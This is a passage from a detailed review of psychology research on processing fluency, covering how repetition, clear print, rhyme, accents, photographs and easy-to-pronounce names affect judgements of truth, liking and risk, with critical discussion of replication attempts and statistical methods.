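The effect on belief also shrank but did not disappear. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a typical participant judged 54 per cent of new statements and 75 per cent of repeated ones true after ten minutes, and 57 and 64 per cent after a week. At a week, people still found repeated statements more believable, although their faces no longer reacted differently to them.

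Stump and colleagues interpret the relaxed brow as a sign of both less effort and more positive feeling. The results fit less effort at least as well as positive feeling, since positive feeling might be expected to show up in the smiling muscle. The researchers point out that this muscle is a less consistent measure of feeling than the frowning muscle, so the lack of a response there doesn't rule out mild pleasure.

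People who frowned less at a statement were also more likely to call it true, and reduced frowning statistically explained part of the effect of repetition. That part seems to have been small. In the model of the ten-minute test, adding the activity of all three muscles lowered the coefficient for repetition only from 0.924 to 0.899. Facial activity is only a rough measure of feeling, so a better measure might explain more. But the experiment gives little reason to think that pleasure is the main link between repetition and belief.

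### Does knowledge protect?

Repetition can increase belief even in statements that contradict what people know, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) reported this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*. Researchers had assumed for decades that repetition mattered only when people didn't know the answer. Later experiments found some effect even for absurd claims such as "The earth is a perfect square".

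Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people decide whether a statement is true. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory for relevant facts and rely on how easy the statement feels only if they find none. In the ease-first model, people answer "true" if the statement feels easy enough, and consult their knowledge only if it doesn't. If neither ease nor knowledge gives an answer, people guess.

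Let K be the probability of finding the relevant knowledge, F the probability that ease produces the answer "true", and G the probability of guessing "true". For a false statement, the probability that someone calls it true is then

knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that people can recall the right answer 90 per cent of the time (K = 0.9) and guess "true" half the time (G = 0.5), and that repetition raises F, the chance that they rely on ease, from 0.1 to 0.3. In the knowledge-first model, the share of people who accept a false statement rises only from 5.5 to 6.5 per cent. In the ease-first model, it rises from 14.5 to 33.5 per cent. For true statements, both models give the same formula, 1 − (1 − K)(1 − F)(1 − G), because ease and knowledge both lead to the answer "true". Researchers can therefore distinguish the models only by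 testing false statements, and the difference is greatest for statements that people know well to be false.

The ease-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better than the knowledge-first model did. But Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first model. The original version of that model assumed that people retrieve knowledge equally easily for true and false statements. "Desert animals often sleep during the day" closely matches what a person has stored in memory, but when the statement is "Desert animals often sleep during the night", the person has to recall a fact that contradicts it and then notice the contradiction.

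Shechter and Klauer revised the knowledge-first model so that knowledge could be harder to retrieve for false statements, and corrected a technical flaw that had made it impossible to estimate ease and guessing separately. They reanalysed seven data sets from six papers, including the one from 2015. Overall, the revised model did about as well as the ease-first model. This may be partly because the false statements were not familiar enough. The 2015 paper counted a falsehood as "known" if 60 per cent of people in an earlier sample had answered the corresponding question correctly.

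Shechter and Klauer ran two experiments, with 324 people in total, to distinguish the knowledge-first model from the ease-first model. In the first, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged 120 as true or false. Some of the false statements were plausible and others were obviously wrong. Repetition had the largest effect on true statements (d = 0.37), a smaller one on plausible falsehoods (0.25) and the smallest on obvious falsehoods (0.17). The knowledge-first model fitted the results well. The ease-first model did not, even when Shechter and Klauer allowed for the possibility that repetition makes less difference to how easy an obvious falsehood feels.

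In the second experiment, 126 students saw either a helpful or an irrelevant fact before each statement. For example, before judging whether a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, some read that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. The helpful facts made answers much more accurate but did not significantly reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the ease-first model, although this time its predictions also differed significantly from the data. Both models predict that repetition affects false statements more than true ones, but it affected true statements more. The ease-first model did worse partly because it predicts a larger difference in the wrong direction.

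The first experiment is therefore the better evidence for the knowledge-first model. It still found a small effect on obvious falsehoods, which the model can explain if people sometimes fail to retrieve what they know. A third possibility is that people weigh ease and knowledge together, as in the formula J = aK + bF, where K is how strongly knowledge supports the statement. Repetition would then make any statement seem slightly more true, but an absurd one would start so far below the point at which people say "true" that few answers would change. Shechter and Klauer's experiments don't test this possibility, because both models they compared treat knowledge as something a person either retrieves or doesn't.

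The disagreement matters most for statements that people are sure are false. People often only half know about the claims they meet in advertising and politics. For those claims, the two models fit existing data about equally well, and in both, repetition can increase belief.

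## Clear print, rhyme and accent as cues to truth

Repeating a statement does more than make it easier to process, so repetition could increase belief for other reasons. Researchers can test the effect of ease separately by making a statement easier to process without repeating it. If ease itself makes claims seem true, people should believe a statement they have never seen before more readily when it is in clear print than when it is in faint print.

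*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) extends this prediction to anything that makes a claim easier to process, unless people notice that the source of the ease is irrelevant or have a reason to think harder. It cites supporting experiments on colour contrast, fonts, accents, sound quality, rhyme and photographs. Several of these effects are small or hard to reproduce, and some may have causes other than ease.

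### Print colour

The first test was the Osorno experiment, described in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*. Each student judged 32 statements that placed a city in a country, half of them about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Reber and Schwarz report that students called the fainter statements true about half the time, as expected by chance, and the clearer ones true significantly more often. Students apparently guessed when the print was faint, and clear print led them to guess "true" more often.

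The effect was very small (d = 0.13), about a third the size of the corrected average effect of repetition. In the first experiment of *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach again made statements seem truer by directly making them easier to process.

Print contrast may affect judged truth mainly when it changes. Whittlesea and Williams had argued that ease feels like familiarity only when it is surprising, and the same could apply to truth. A clear statement would then seem truer after a run of faint ones than after other clear ones. In *Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth*, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2007) found that such unexpected changes in contrast influenced judged truth.

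Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce the effect of clear print on judged truth in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They varied how many statements in a row appeared in high or low contrast before a switch, and added a colour-calibration phase in one condition. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. Unexpected changes in contrast did not affect truth judgements either.

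The reading times make this null result more informative because they show that contrast did affect processing, even though belief didn't change. Without them, the null result could mean that the material didn't differ enough in difficulty, a particular worry online, where researchers can't control people's screens. People may have read the faint print more slowly without feeling that it was harder. But if readers don't notice a difference like that, print colour is unlikely to bias many judgements outside the laboratory.

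Two studies can miss a very small effect, so Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones in a meta-analysis. They concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought. If researchers have tended to publish only successful experiments, even the combined results will exaggerate the effect.

Recent evidence also supports the effect. In the two experiments by Vogel and colleagues, people rated high-contrast statements as truer than low-contrast ones by 0.10 and 0.24 points on a six-point scale, and both differences were statistically significant. The low-contrast statements were extremely faint, with a contrast ratio below 1.5, where 1 is invisible and black on white is 21. In the second experiment, which found the larger difference, each statement also disappeared after five seconds. Some people may not have finished reading the faint ones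 and may have guessed near the middle of the scale. Because the average rating was above the middle, these guesses would have lowered the average for faint statements even if nobody used ease of reading as a sign of truth.

Clear print may therefore make statements seem very slightly truer, but the effect is too small and unreliable to be strong evidence that ease causes belief.

### Rhyme and wording

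In 2000 McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that people judged "Woes unite foes" to be more accurate than "Woes unite enemies". The two sayings mean the same thing, so the difference must come from how they sound. It is less clear that rhyme has this effect by making a saying easier to process. A rhyming saying sounds like a proverb, and people may assume that proverbs survive because they contain some truth. People also can't look up whether such a saying is accurate, so their ratings may partly reflect how well it is phrased.

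In 2010, Hansen and Wänke tested a subtler change in wording. They compared concrete statements, such as "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson", with more abstract versions, such as "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". (Both are false, because Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote the play.) They reasoned that a verb like "wrote" brings to mind a vivid event that seems easy to verify, whereas "is by" does not. The 46 participants rated the concrete versions as truer (dz = 0.48, meaning the average difference in ratings was about half the standard deviation of that difference across participants).

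Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment in a registered report, using the original statements in translation and advice from one of the original researchers. They also added new statements, because some of the originals concerned Swiss culture and history and might have felt remote to British and American participants. These are the results for the original statements, on a six-point scale:

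| | People analysed | Concrete | Abstract | dz | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, on paper | 246 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Online participants | 220 | 3.66 | 3.63 | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and both intervals exclude an effect half as large as the original. Averaging the two experiments gives a dz of about 0.09, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.19. A tiny effect is possible, but it would amount to 0.03 points on the scale. The new statements made little difference.

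This is strong evidence against the original finding but weaker evidence about the effect of ease. Henderson and colleagues had raters confirm that the concrete versions were more concrete, but did not have them confirm that those versions were easier to process. "The Roe River flows into the Missouri River" may be no easier to read than "The Roe River is a tributary of the Missouri River".

Familiar phrasing may have more influence. Schwarz and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang and Schwarz in which people were more likely to believe claims made up of words that often occur together in everyday language. Such a claim can be new to readers even though they have met its phrases repeatedly over years of reading and conversation.

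### Foreign accents

Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, proposed that a foreign accent makes speakers less believable because it makes them harder to understand. Prejudice could produce the same result, so the researchers tried to make the speakers' own knowledge irrelevant. Each participant first recorded five trivia statements from the experimenter, and only then learned which were true. When participants later listened to other people's recordings, they knew that those speakers had also read from a script.

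Twenty-eight native speakers of American English heard 45 statements, such as "Ants don't sleep", and marked how true each seemed on a 14-centimetre line from false to true. On average they placed statements in a native accent at 7.59 centimetres, those in a mild foreign accent at 6.95 and those in a heavy one at 6.84. The difference in ratings between native and foreign accents was about 5 per cent of the line.

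If difficulty caused the disbelief, heavy accents should have reduced belief more than mild ones, but the two did not differ significantly. Lev-Ari and Keysar suggest that listeners may have noticed the heavy accents and partly corrected for them. In a second experiment, they told 27 people that the study was about whether difficult speech is less believable, and had them rate how hard each speaker was to understand. Mild accents no longer lowered belief, but heavy ones still did. These listeners seem to have partly corrected for the difficulty, though they may also have tried to avoid seeming biased because they knew what the study was testing.

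Using only three speakers of each kind was a more basic weakness. The analysis allowed for differences between listeners and between statements, but not between speakers, so one or two hesitant voices could have contributed to the result.

Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, used nearly the same method with 65 students in Texas and found no reliable difference between a native speaker and speakers with Brazilian or Korean accents. They had checked that the accented recordings sounded foreign, but not that they were hard to understand. In another experiment, 60 students listened to product reviews and estimated prices. A separate group rated the accented reviews harder to understand, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.1 for native speakers. Students estimated higher prices after favourable reviews, so they were paying attention,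 but the reviewer's accent made no reliable difference.

Background noise is in some ways a better test than accent, because it makes speech harder to follow without suggesting anything about the speaker. Souza and Markman mixed one native speaker's statements with white noise or a babble of voices at different volumes. Louder noise made the statements harder to understand but did not make them seem less true. However, the two groups that heard clear differences in difficulty had only 26 and 13 people. Listeners may also have discounted the difficulty because noise was so obviously the cause. Schwarz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Newman and Schwarz in which people found sources more credible when the sound quality was better.

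A later study seemed to provide much stronger evidence that ease of understanding affects belief. In 2021 Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari tested 220 British listeners. Some first heard eight short passages in Polish-accented English, and the others heard the same passages in British accents. All then rated trivia statements in both accents from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Listeners who had first heard British accents gave British-accented statements an average of 60 and Polish-accented ones 38. For those who had first heard the Polish accent, the averages were 58 and 44. This group also transcribed Polish-accented speech more accurately, which suggested that they believed it more because they understood it better.

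Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, repeated this study with the same recordings and 216 people, following a preregistered plan. The average rating was between 53 and 55 for both accents, with or without practice. People who agreed more with negative stereotypes of Polish migrants gave lower ratings for both accents.

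This null result is weaker evidence about ease than the one on colour contrast. Without any practice, the new listeners correctly transcribed about 50 of 60 words of Polish-accented speech, compared with 36 in the original study. If they found the accent easy to follow, the theory does not predict that they would doubt what they heard, as Barlow and colleagues point out. The original evidence also had a flaw. Practised listeners had already heard the exact recordings they later transcribed, so their better scores may have come partly from remembering the sentences.

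Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, used far more voices, with 20 native speakers of Italian and 20 foreign speakers from 16 countries. Sixty Italians each heard either the native or the foreign speakers. On a six-point scale, they rated new statements at 3.58 in native accents and 3.50 in foreign ones, not a significant difference. Repetition raised ratings by about 0.6 points in both groups, so the method could detect at least some influences on belief.

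Lorenzoni and colleagues gave each listener only one kind of accent to make them less likely to compare natives with foreigners. But this also kept them from comparing easy speech with difficult speech, and ease tends to have less influence without that comparison. The listeners also didn't rate the foreign speakers as significantly harder to understand. People may also make allowances for foreigners, which could hide an effect of ease. In a 2022 study by Lorenzoni and others, people trusted written statements more when they thought a foreign speaker had made them.

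These experiments leave it uncertain whether foreign accents reduce belief, and even less certain that any reduction occurs because accented speech is harder to process. The larger studies that found no effect mostly used speech that listeners could follow well, while the studies with harder speech were small. Listeners may still be prejudiced against foreign speakers in ordinary life, where they usually assume that people are expressing their own views.

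### Photographs and names

In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (2015), Newman, Garry and colleagues studied whether a photograph can make a claim more believable without providing evidence for it. They took the word "truthiness" from the comedian Stephen Colbert, who used it for truth that comes from the gut. One claim they showed people was that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches. Some people saw it with a picture of macadamia nuts, some with a picture of a rubbish bin and some with no picture.

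In the first of eight experiments, 208 people each judged 24 difficult claims, a third with a related photo, a third with an unrelated photo and a third with no photo. They were more inclined to answer "true" when a claim had a related photo than when it had none (d = 0.20). Unrelated photos made no significant difference. When each person instead saw only one type of photo, mixed with claims that had none, related photos still increased belief and unrelated ones reduced it. When each person saw only one of the three kinds of claim, photos had no effect.

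A related photo may make a claim's subject easier to picture, but people may also search the photo for support. Newman and colleagues give the example of a claim that the liquid metal in a thermometer is magnesium. Someone looking at a photo of a thermometer can see that it contains a liquid metal, may remember that magnesium is a metal, and may treat this as evidence for the claim.

If related photos increased belief only because people were searching for support, they should have done so even among people who saw a photo with every claim. They did not, which suggests that people were responding to how easy a claim felt compared with the others. Photos may therefore have little influence of this kind on a news site that puts a picture beside every story.

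Names may affect belief less directly. Schwarz and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2017 in which people found sources more trustworthy when their names were easy to pronounce. In their account, people judge a claim partly by whether it fits what they know, whether other people agree and whether the source is credible. An easy name feels familiar, which could make the source seem credible and the claim more believable.

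That inference takes more steps than the one for clear print, and it should fail when people know something about the source. Names also suggest where someone comes from, and which names are easy to pronounce depends on the listener's native language. Researchers therefore need to compare easy and difficult names from the same part of the world, or they may measure attitudes to foreigners instead.

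### Ease of seeing and ease of understanding

Vogel and colleagues propose that clear print has so little influence on judged truth because people rely most on the kind of ease that seems relevant to the question. Truth depends on what a statement means, so ease of understanding should matter more than ease of seeing. Ease of seeing should matter more when people judge beauty.

A 2018 memory experiment by Lanska and Westerman provided some support for this idea. People studied words while paying attention to either how the words looked or how they sounded. In a later recognition test, visual ease influenced people more if they had attended to appearance, and ease based on sound influenced them more if they had attended to sound.

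In their own first experiment, Vogel and colleagues told people in advance whether they would be judging truth or beauty. People judging beauty might therefore have ignored what the statements said. In the second experiment, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and learned which judgement to make only after it had disappeared. These are the differences in average ratings, in points on six-point scales:

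| | Truth, experiment 1 | Truth, experiment 2 | Beauty, experiment 1 | Beauty, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated content minus new | 0.43 | 0.82 | No significant difference | 0.16 |
| High contrast minus low | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.28 |

The pattern was the same in both experiments, so it doesn't depend on people ignoring the words. Vogel and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found effects of contrast on judged truth because contrast was the only source of ease that varied, and people use a less relevant cue when they have nothing better. But Aktepe and Heck didn't repeat any statements either, and they detected no effect of contrast on belief.

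The proposal could also help to explain why people respond quickly to statements that contradict earlier ones but judge them less true. Response times depend on both how easy the words are to read and how easy they are to make sense of. A contradiction may be quick to read because its words are familiar, yet hard to fit with what the reader already remembers. Vogel and colleagues therefore regard the coherence that Unkelbach and Rom describe as a form of conceptual fluency. This makes the two theories compatible but harder to tell apart. Unless researchers can measure ease of understanding separately from coherence, they could attribute almost any result on judged truth to conceptual fluency.

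Schwarz and colleagues agree with Alter and Oppenheimer and see no need to separate the kinds of ease. A peer reviewer of the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues made a related objection to ranking the kinds of fluency. The reviewer accepted that changes in contrast have affected judged truth less than repetition has, but argued that this finding applies only to those two manipulations. Repetition may have increased how easy the statements felt more than the change in contrast did. Researchers would have to make sure that both manipulations changed felt ease by the same amount before concluding that conceptual fluency matters more for judged truth.

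The objection is sound for judgements of truth alone. It can't fully explain the results of Vogel and colleagues, because contrast had by far the larger effect on beauty. But those results don't require two kinds of ease. Pale letters on a similar background may look ugly for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to read. Repeated content may seem truer partly because people remember it. If so, contrast and repetition would each directly affect one of the two judgements, and differences in ease might explain only a small part of the pattern.

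In a fairer comparison, people would rate how easy the statements feel, and researchers would adjust the contrast until faint print reduced ease as much as unfamiliar content does. This may be difficult, because print that faint might be unreadable.

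## Ease, liking and perceived risk

In experiments by Vogel and colleagues, clear print made statements look much more attractive but barely more believable. Psychologists studied liking before they studied judgements of truth, and their work on liking began with repetition.

### Mere exposure

Zajonc (1968) proposed that repeatedly encountering something is enough to make people like it more. Psychologists now call this the mere-exposure effect. *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* introduces the hypothesis with the story of a student who attended a speech class at Oregon State University in 1967 inside a big black bag, with only bare feet showing. According to the professor, the other students were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly.

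Some of Zajonc's evidence was correlational. For example, students preferred the vegetables that American farms produced the most of, but farmers may grow what people like. To find out whether exposure was the cause, Zajonc showed 72 people invented "Turkish" words such as "nansoma". Each word appeared between 0 and 25 times, and participants said it aloud each time. They then guessed whether it meant something good or bad. Different participants saw different words often, so the sound of particular words couldn't explain the result. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less. If exposure made no difference, the chance of this would be 0.5¹², or about 1 in 4,000.

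Repetition had also made the words easier to say, which Zajonc regarded as a problem. When 22 other students rated how easy the words were to pronounce, the easier words tended to have better ratings (r = 0.46). He therefore repeated the experiment with characters that looked Chinese, which participants could not pronounce. All but one of the characters again received better ratings when participants had seen them more often. Zajonc acknowledged that the characters might still have become easier to recognise. Later researchers proposed that this ease was why people liked them.

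### Is ease itself pleasant?

Ease might feel neutral, and people might mistake it for liking because they are asked what they like. Mandler and colleagues favoured this explanation because their participants tended to choose familiar shapes whatever the question. Alternatively, ease might itself feel slightly good, an idea known as the hedonic marking of fluency.

One way to test whether ease of processing is neutral or pleasant is to ask people how ugly something is. If ease is neutral, they should mistake it for a sign of ugliness and rate easy things as uglier. If ease is pleasant, they should rate easy things as less ugly.

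Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments*, reported three experiments that varied how easily people could perceive images without repeating the images. In the first, people saw slightly degraded drawings of everyday objects, each after an outline that flashed too quickly to notice. They judged a drawing prettier when the outline matched it, and a separate group recognised these drawings faster. In the second, people found circles prettier and less ugly when the circles contrasted more with the background. In the third, people liked patterns more and disliked them less when they saw the patterns for longer.

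These results favour the view that ease is pleasant, but their quality is uneven. The outlines had a small effect (d = 0.24). Contrast had a much larger one, but Albrecht and Carbon (2014) point out in *The Fluency Amplification Model* that asking whether a circle is pretty is so odd that participants could guess the question is really about contrast.

In 2001, Reber and Schwarz tested whether people dislike the look of faint circles or the difficulty of seeing them. They showed circles for between 0.3 and 10 seconds. A faint circle looks just as faint after ten seconds, but by then it is no harder to make out than a clear one. Contrast affected how attractive people found the circles at the shorter durations but not at ten seconds, as we would expect if ease was responsible.

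Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001), in *Mind at ease puts a smile on the face*, looked for signs of pleasure in people's faces. They showed people neutral pictures and made some easier to process, either with a matching outline or by showing them for longer. Within three seconds, before participants gave any rating, the easier pictures produced more activity in the muscle used for smiling. They made no difference to the muscle used for frowning.

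Stump and colleagues found the opposite pattern with repeated statements, which reduced frowning but did not increase smiling. Their participants were judging truth, while Winkielman and Cacioppo's were about to report how much they liked the pictures. People attending to their likes and dislikes may show pleasure more readily. If so, easy processing may not make people smile in everyday situations where nobody has asked what they like.

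In a 2003 study by Winkielman and Fazendeiro, people liked pictures more after a related word, such as a lock after "key", than after an unrelated one, such as a desk after "snow". The researchers played the same kind of background music that Schwarz and colleagues had used in their study of assertiveness. The preference remained when people were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, but disappeared when they were told that it might affect their feelings about the pictures. This suggests that people were relying on a pleasant feeling and not directly on ease. But a warning about feelings is broad, and it may have made people distrust any reaction they had.

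Ease did not make things seem uglier or less likeable in any of these experiments, so they are evidence against the idea that ease is neutral. The pleasure of ease seems faint, though, and people apparently ignore it once they have another explanation for it.

### A theory of beauty

Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, built these findings into a theory of beauty, by which they meant immediate pleasure in an object. They did not claim to explain artistic merit, since a painting can be important without being pleasant to look at. The theory makes four assumptions:

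1. Some objects are easier to process than others, for instance because they are symmetrical, clear, familiar or typical of their kind.
2. Easy processing feels pleasant.
3. People use this pleasure to judge how beautiful an object is, unless they have reason to think it irrelevant.
4. The pleasure has most influence when the ease is surprising and its source is unknown. People discount it when they attribute it to something irrelevant.

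On this theory, people like symmetry because it makes objects easier to process. A good test is to keep the amount of symmetry the same and vary how easy it is to see. People notice symmetry fastest when the left and right halves of a pattern match, more slowly when the top and bottom match, and slowest when the symmetry is diagonal. In 1991 Palmer showed people the same dot patterns in all three orientations and had them rate how good each was as a figure. The ratings followed the same order, with left-right symmetry highest and diagonal symmetry lowest.

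The theory might also explain why people find average faces attractive. Some biologists think average features are a sign of health in a potential mate, but people also prefer typical dogs, birds and watches. Typical things are generally easier to recognise, which could account for all these preferences. But ease doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In a 2006 study by Winkielman and others, typical dot patterns remained somewhat more attractive after the researchers adjusted for how quickly people processed them.

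Ease might be pleasant because it suggests that something is familiar and so probably safe. Renoult and Mendelson (2019), in *Processing Bias*, favour another explanation, in which pleasure rewards the brain for processing information well, which saves time and energy. They cite an experiment in which newly hatched chicks preferred asymmetrical shapes. Chicks that foraged for themselves came to prefer symmetrical ones, but hand-fed chicks did not. Symmetry may therefore become attractive through practice in recognising and handling objects.

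### Complex music and dull patterns

If people like things more when they are easier to process, they should prefer a single note to a chord and never tire of a song. Reber and colleagues give several replies to this objection.

People know why a single note is easy to process, so its ease doesn't surprise them and gives them little pleasure. They expect a complex piece to be difficult, and enjoy it more if it turns out to be easy to follow. Complexity can also make things easier to process. People recognise some complex shapes faster than simple ones, because seeing one part of a complex shape can help them identify the others. Musicians often like harmonies that other listeners find harsh, possibly because years of practice make those harmonies easier to process. Experts may also judge by artistic merit instead of pleasure.

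Each reply is reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to refute. It can attribute a preference for a simple tune to ease, and a preference for a complex one to greater ease than listeners expected. Tam raised a similar objection to the idea that familiarity depends on surprise. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring how easy people expect a piece to be, and how easy they find it, before asking whether they like it. Reber and colleagues agree that researchers should measure ease instead of inferring it from simplicity, and they acknowledged in 2004 that their account of expectations was untested.

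In a 1998 study by Van den Bergh and Vrana, people liked things more the more often they saw them, up to nine times. After 27 times, liking had risen further if the repetition was hard to notice, but had fallen if it was obvious. Reber and colleagues suggest that people who noticed the repetition discounted the ease it caused. That could explain why someone's liking for a song returns to where it began, but not why they come to dislike it. Boredom explains both, and people are more likely to be bored by repetition they notice.

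In 2015 Graf and Landwehr proposed that liking can come from either pleasure or interest. Things that are easy to process give pleasure as soon as people see or hear them. Interest comes later, if people think about something difficult and begin to make sense of it. A plain wallpaper pattern can be pleasant but dull, because there is nothing to work out. A difficult piece of music may be unpleasant at first, then either become interesting as the listener starts to hear its structure or remain confusing.

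This proposal explains the appeal of complex music better than surprise does, because people can enjoy a piece that they still find difficult. It also limits the original theory, since ease would explain only the immediate pleasure. A single rating of liking can't show whether a person means pleasure or interest, so researchers need to ask about each separately.

### Does ease make bad things worse?

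Most of these experiments used neutral or mildly pleasant things. In 1972, Brickman and colleagues found that repetition made people like abstract paintings more if they initially liked them or felt neutral about them, but less if they initially disliked them. Albrecht and Carbon therefore propose that ease strengthens whatever reaction people already have, so it would make an unpleasant picture more unpleasant.

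They tested this with 60 photographs that ranged from very repulsive to very attractive. Before each photograph, an outline appeared for 7 milliseconds, which either matched the photograph or came from a different one. Thirty-five people rated how each photograph affected them on a six-point scale. In a second experiment with 39 people, the outlines appeared for 100 milliseconds. The table shows how much higher the average ratings were after matching outlines:

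| Type of photograph | 7-millisecond outline | 100-millisecond outline |
|---|---|---|
| Very unpleasant | −0.08 | +0.03 |
| Mildly unpleasant | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Neutral | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Mildly pleasant | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Very pleasant | +0.09 | +0.08 |

In the first experiment, the differences were statistically significant for very unpleasant, mildly pleasant and very pleasant photographs. In the second, the difference was significant only for very pleasant photographs.

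Reber and colleagues had already offered another explanation for such results. They suggest that when a picture of a rotting carcass is easier to process, people see more clearly how unpleasant it is. The ease could still be slightly pleasant, but disgust would outweigh it. Albrecht and Carbon argue that longer outlines should then have made unpleasant photographs seem even worse, which did not happen. But 28 of the 39 participants in the second experiment noticed the outlines, so they may have discounted the outlines' influence. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two explanations is right.

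It is also uncertain how much the outlines affected ease. Albrecht and Carbon checked this with only ten students, who judged whether photographs were upside down slightly faster after matching outlines. They report a two-tailed p of .044, but their test statistic (t = 1.74 with 59 degrees of freedom) gives about .09. Halberstadt found that people rated typical guns as more attractive than unusual ones, whereas the amplification theory predicts that typical examples of unpleasant things should seem worse. The theory plausibly explains some results, but the evidence that ease makes unpleasant things seem worse is weak.

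### Names that sound dangerous

Zajonc thought people preferred familiar things because unfamiliar ones might be dangerous. If people also take ease as a sign of familiarity, things that are hard to process should seem riskier. Song and Schwarz tested this in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky* (2009) with invented food additives. From a set of 12-letter names, they chose the five that a small group of people found easiest to pronounce, such as Magnalroxate, and the five that the group found hardest, such as Hnegripitrom.

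In the first study, 20 students rated how harmful the additives were. In the second, 15 students also rated how new each substance seemed. A third study, with 35 students, used Native American names for amusement-park rides. Some students imagined feeling unwell and rated how risky each ride was, meaning how likely it was to make them sick. Others imagined looking for excitement and rated how adventurous each ride would be. These are the average ratings on seven-point scales:

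| | Easy names | Hard names |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of additives, study 1 | 3.70 | 4.12 |
| Harmfulness of additives, study 2 | 3.68 | 4.76 |
| Novelty of additives, study 2 | 3.69 | 4.72 |
| Riskiness of rides, study 3 | 3.02 | 4.35 |
| Adventurousness of rides, study 3 | 3.06 | 4.04 |

The study of rides tested whether the pleasantness of ease could explain the results. Students thought the rides with hard names were both riskier and more exciting. If easy names had made people feel good about a ride, the rides with easy names should have seemed safer and more exciting. This suggests that the students were relying on how unfamiliar the names seemed. In the second study, novelty statistically explained part of the effect on harmfulness, but only 15 people rated both qualities, so this is weak evidence that novelty was the cause.

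### New names, different results

Štěpán Bahník and Marek Vranka at first expected the effect to reverse for some categories. People hear more about dangerous criminals than about harmless ones, so a criminal whose name is easy to process might seem more dangerous. In one early study, participants judged criminals with easy names more dangerous, but in the next, after the researchers replaced two of the names, participants judged such criminals less dangerous. The results seemed to depend more on the particular names than on the category.

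In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* (2017), Bahník and Vranka report that the original effect did not carry over to new names. Bahník's doctoral thesis, *Processing fluency and judgment* (2016), describes the experiments in detail. To avoid choosing names that happened to suit the hypothesis, the researchers made new ones, such as Enzalutmmide, by randomly changing letters in the names of real medicines. They compared these with Song and Schwarz's ten names in two experiments, one with 572 people online and the other with 186 in a Czech laboratory.

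The table shows how much the ratings changed for each additional point of pronounceability, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Negative numbers mean that easier names seemed less harmful or less novel.

| | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, online | −0.48 (−0.79 to −0.17) | −0.11 (−0.39 to 0.16) |
| Harmfulness, laboratory | −0.15 (−0.27 to −0.04) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.06) |
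| Novelty, laboratory | −0.23 (−0.34 to −0.12) | −0.20 (−0.31 to −0.09) |

The original names again showed the effect on perceived harm, but the new ones did not. New names may still have a small effect, and the difference between original and new names was statistically significant only when Bahník combined the two experiments. The novelty ratings are a more serious problem for Song and Schwarz's explanation. Hard new names seemed more novel, as they predicted, but this did not make the additives seem detectably more harmful, which suggests that people in this task did not treat unfamiliarity as a sign of danger.

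The ride study had a different flaw, in that Song and Schwarz's three hard names were all longer than the three easy ones. Bahník and Vranka collected ratings of 206 ride names from 950 people. Longer names seemed riskier and more adventurous, but once the researchers took length into account, ease of pronunciation made no detectable difference. If long names seemed risky because they were hard to say, pronounceability ratings should have predicted risk better than length did. They didn't, and with roughly 70 of these ratings for each name, poor measurement is unlikely to be the reason. The original six names showed no effect either, with average ratings of 4.51 for the easy names and 4.43 for the hard ones.

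### Why more participants don't help

Magnalroxate may seem safer than Hnegripitrom because it is easier to say, or because it resembles "magnesium". With only five easy names and five hard ones, a few such associations can produce a difference unrelated to ease. Researchers can reduce this problem through stimulus sampling, which means using a large, preferably random, selection of names.

Most researchers calculate statistical significance as if the names in the experiment were the only ones they cared about. The result then shows whether other people would respond to these names in the same way, but not whether people would respond similarly to other names. If each person rates every name, the standard error that takes both into account is

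standard error = √(2w² / k + p² / n)

where k is the number of names of each kind and n is the number of people. The standard deviation w measures how much equally pronounceable names differ in perceived harm, and p measures how much people differ in the gap between their ratings of hard and easy names.

Song and Schwarz's first study had k = 5 and n = 20, and its results imply that p was about 0.8. If w was 0.5, the standard error was about 0.36 points, almost as large as the 0.42-point difference they found. Testing 2,000 people instead of 20 would reduce the standard error only to 0.32, because the first part of the formula doesn't depend on the number of people. Using 50 names of each kind with the original 20 people would reduce it to about 0.2.

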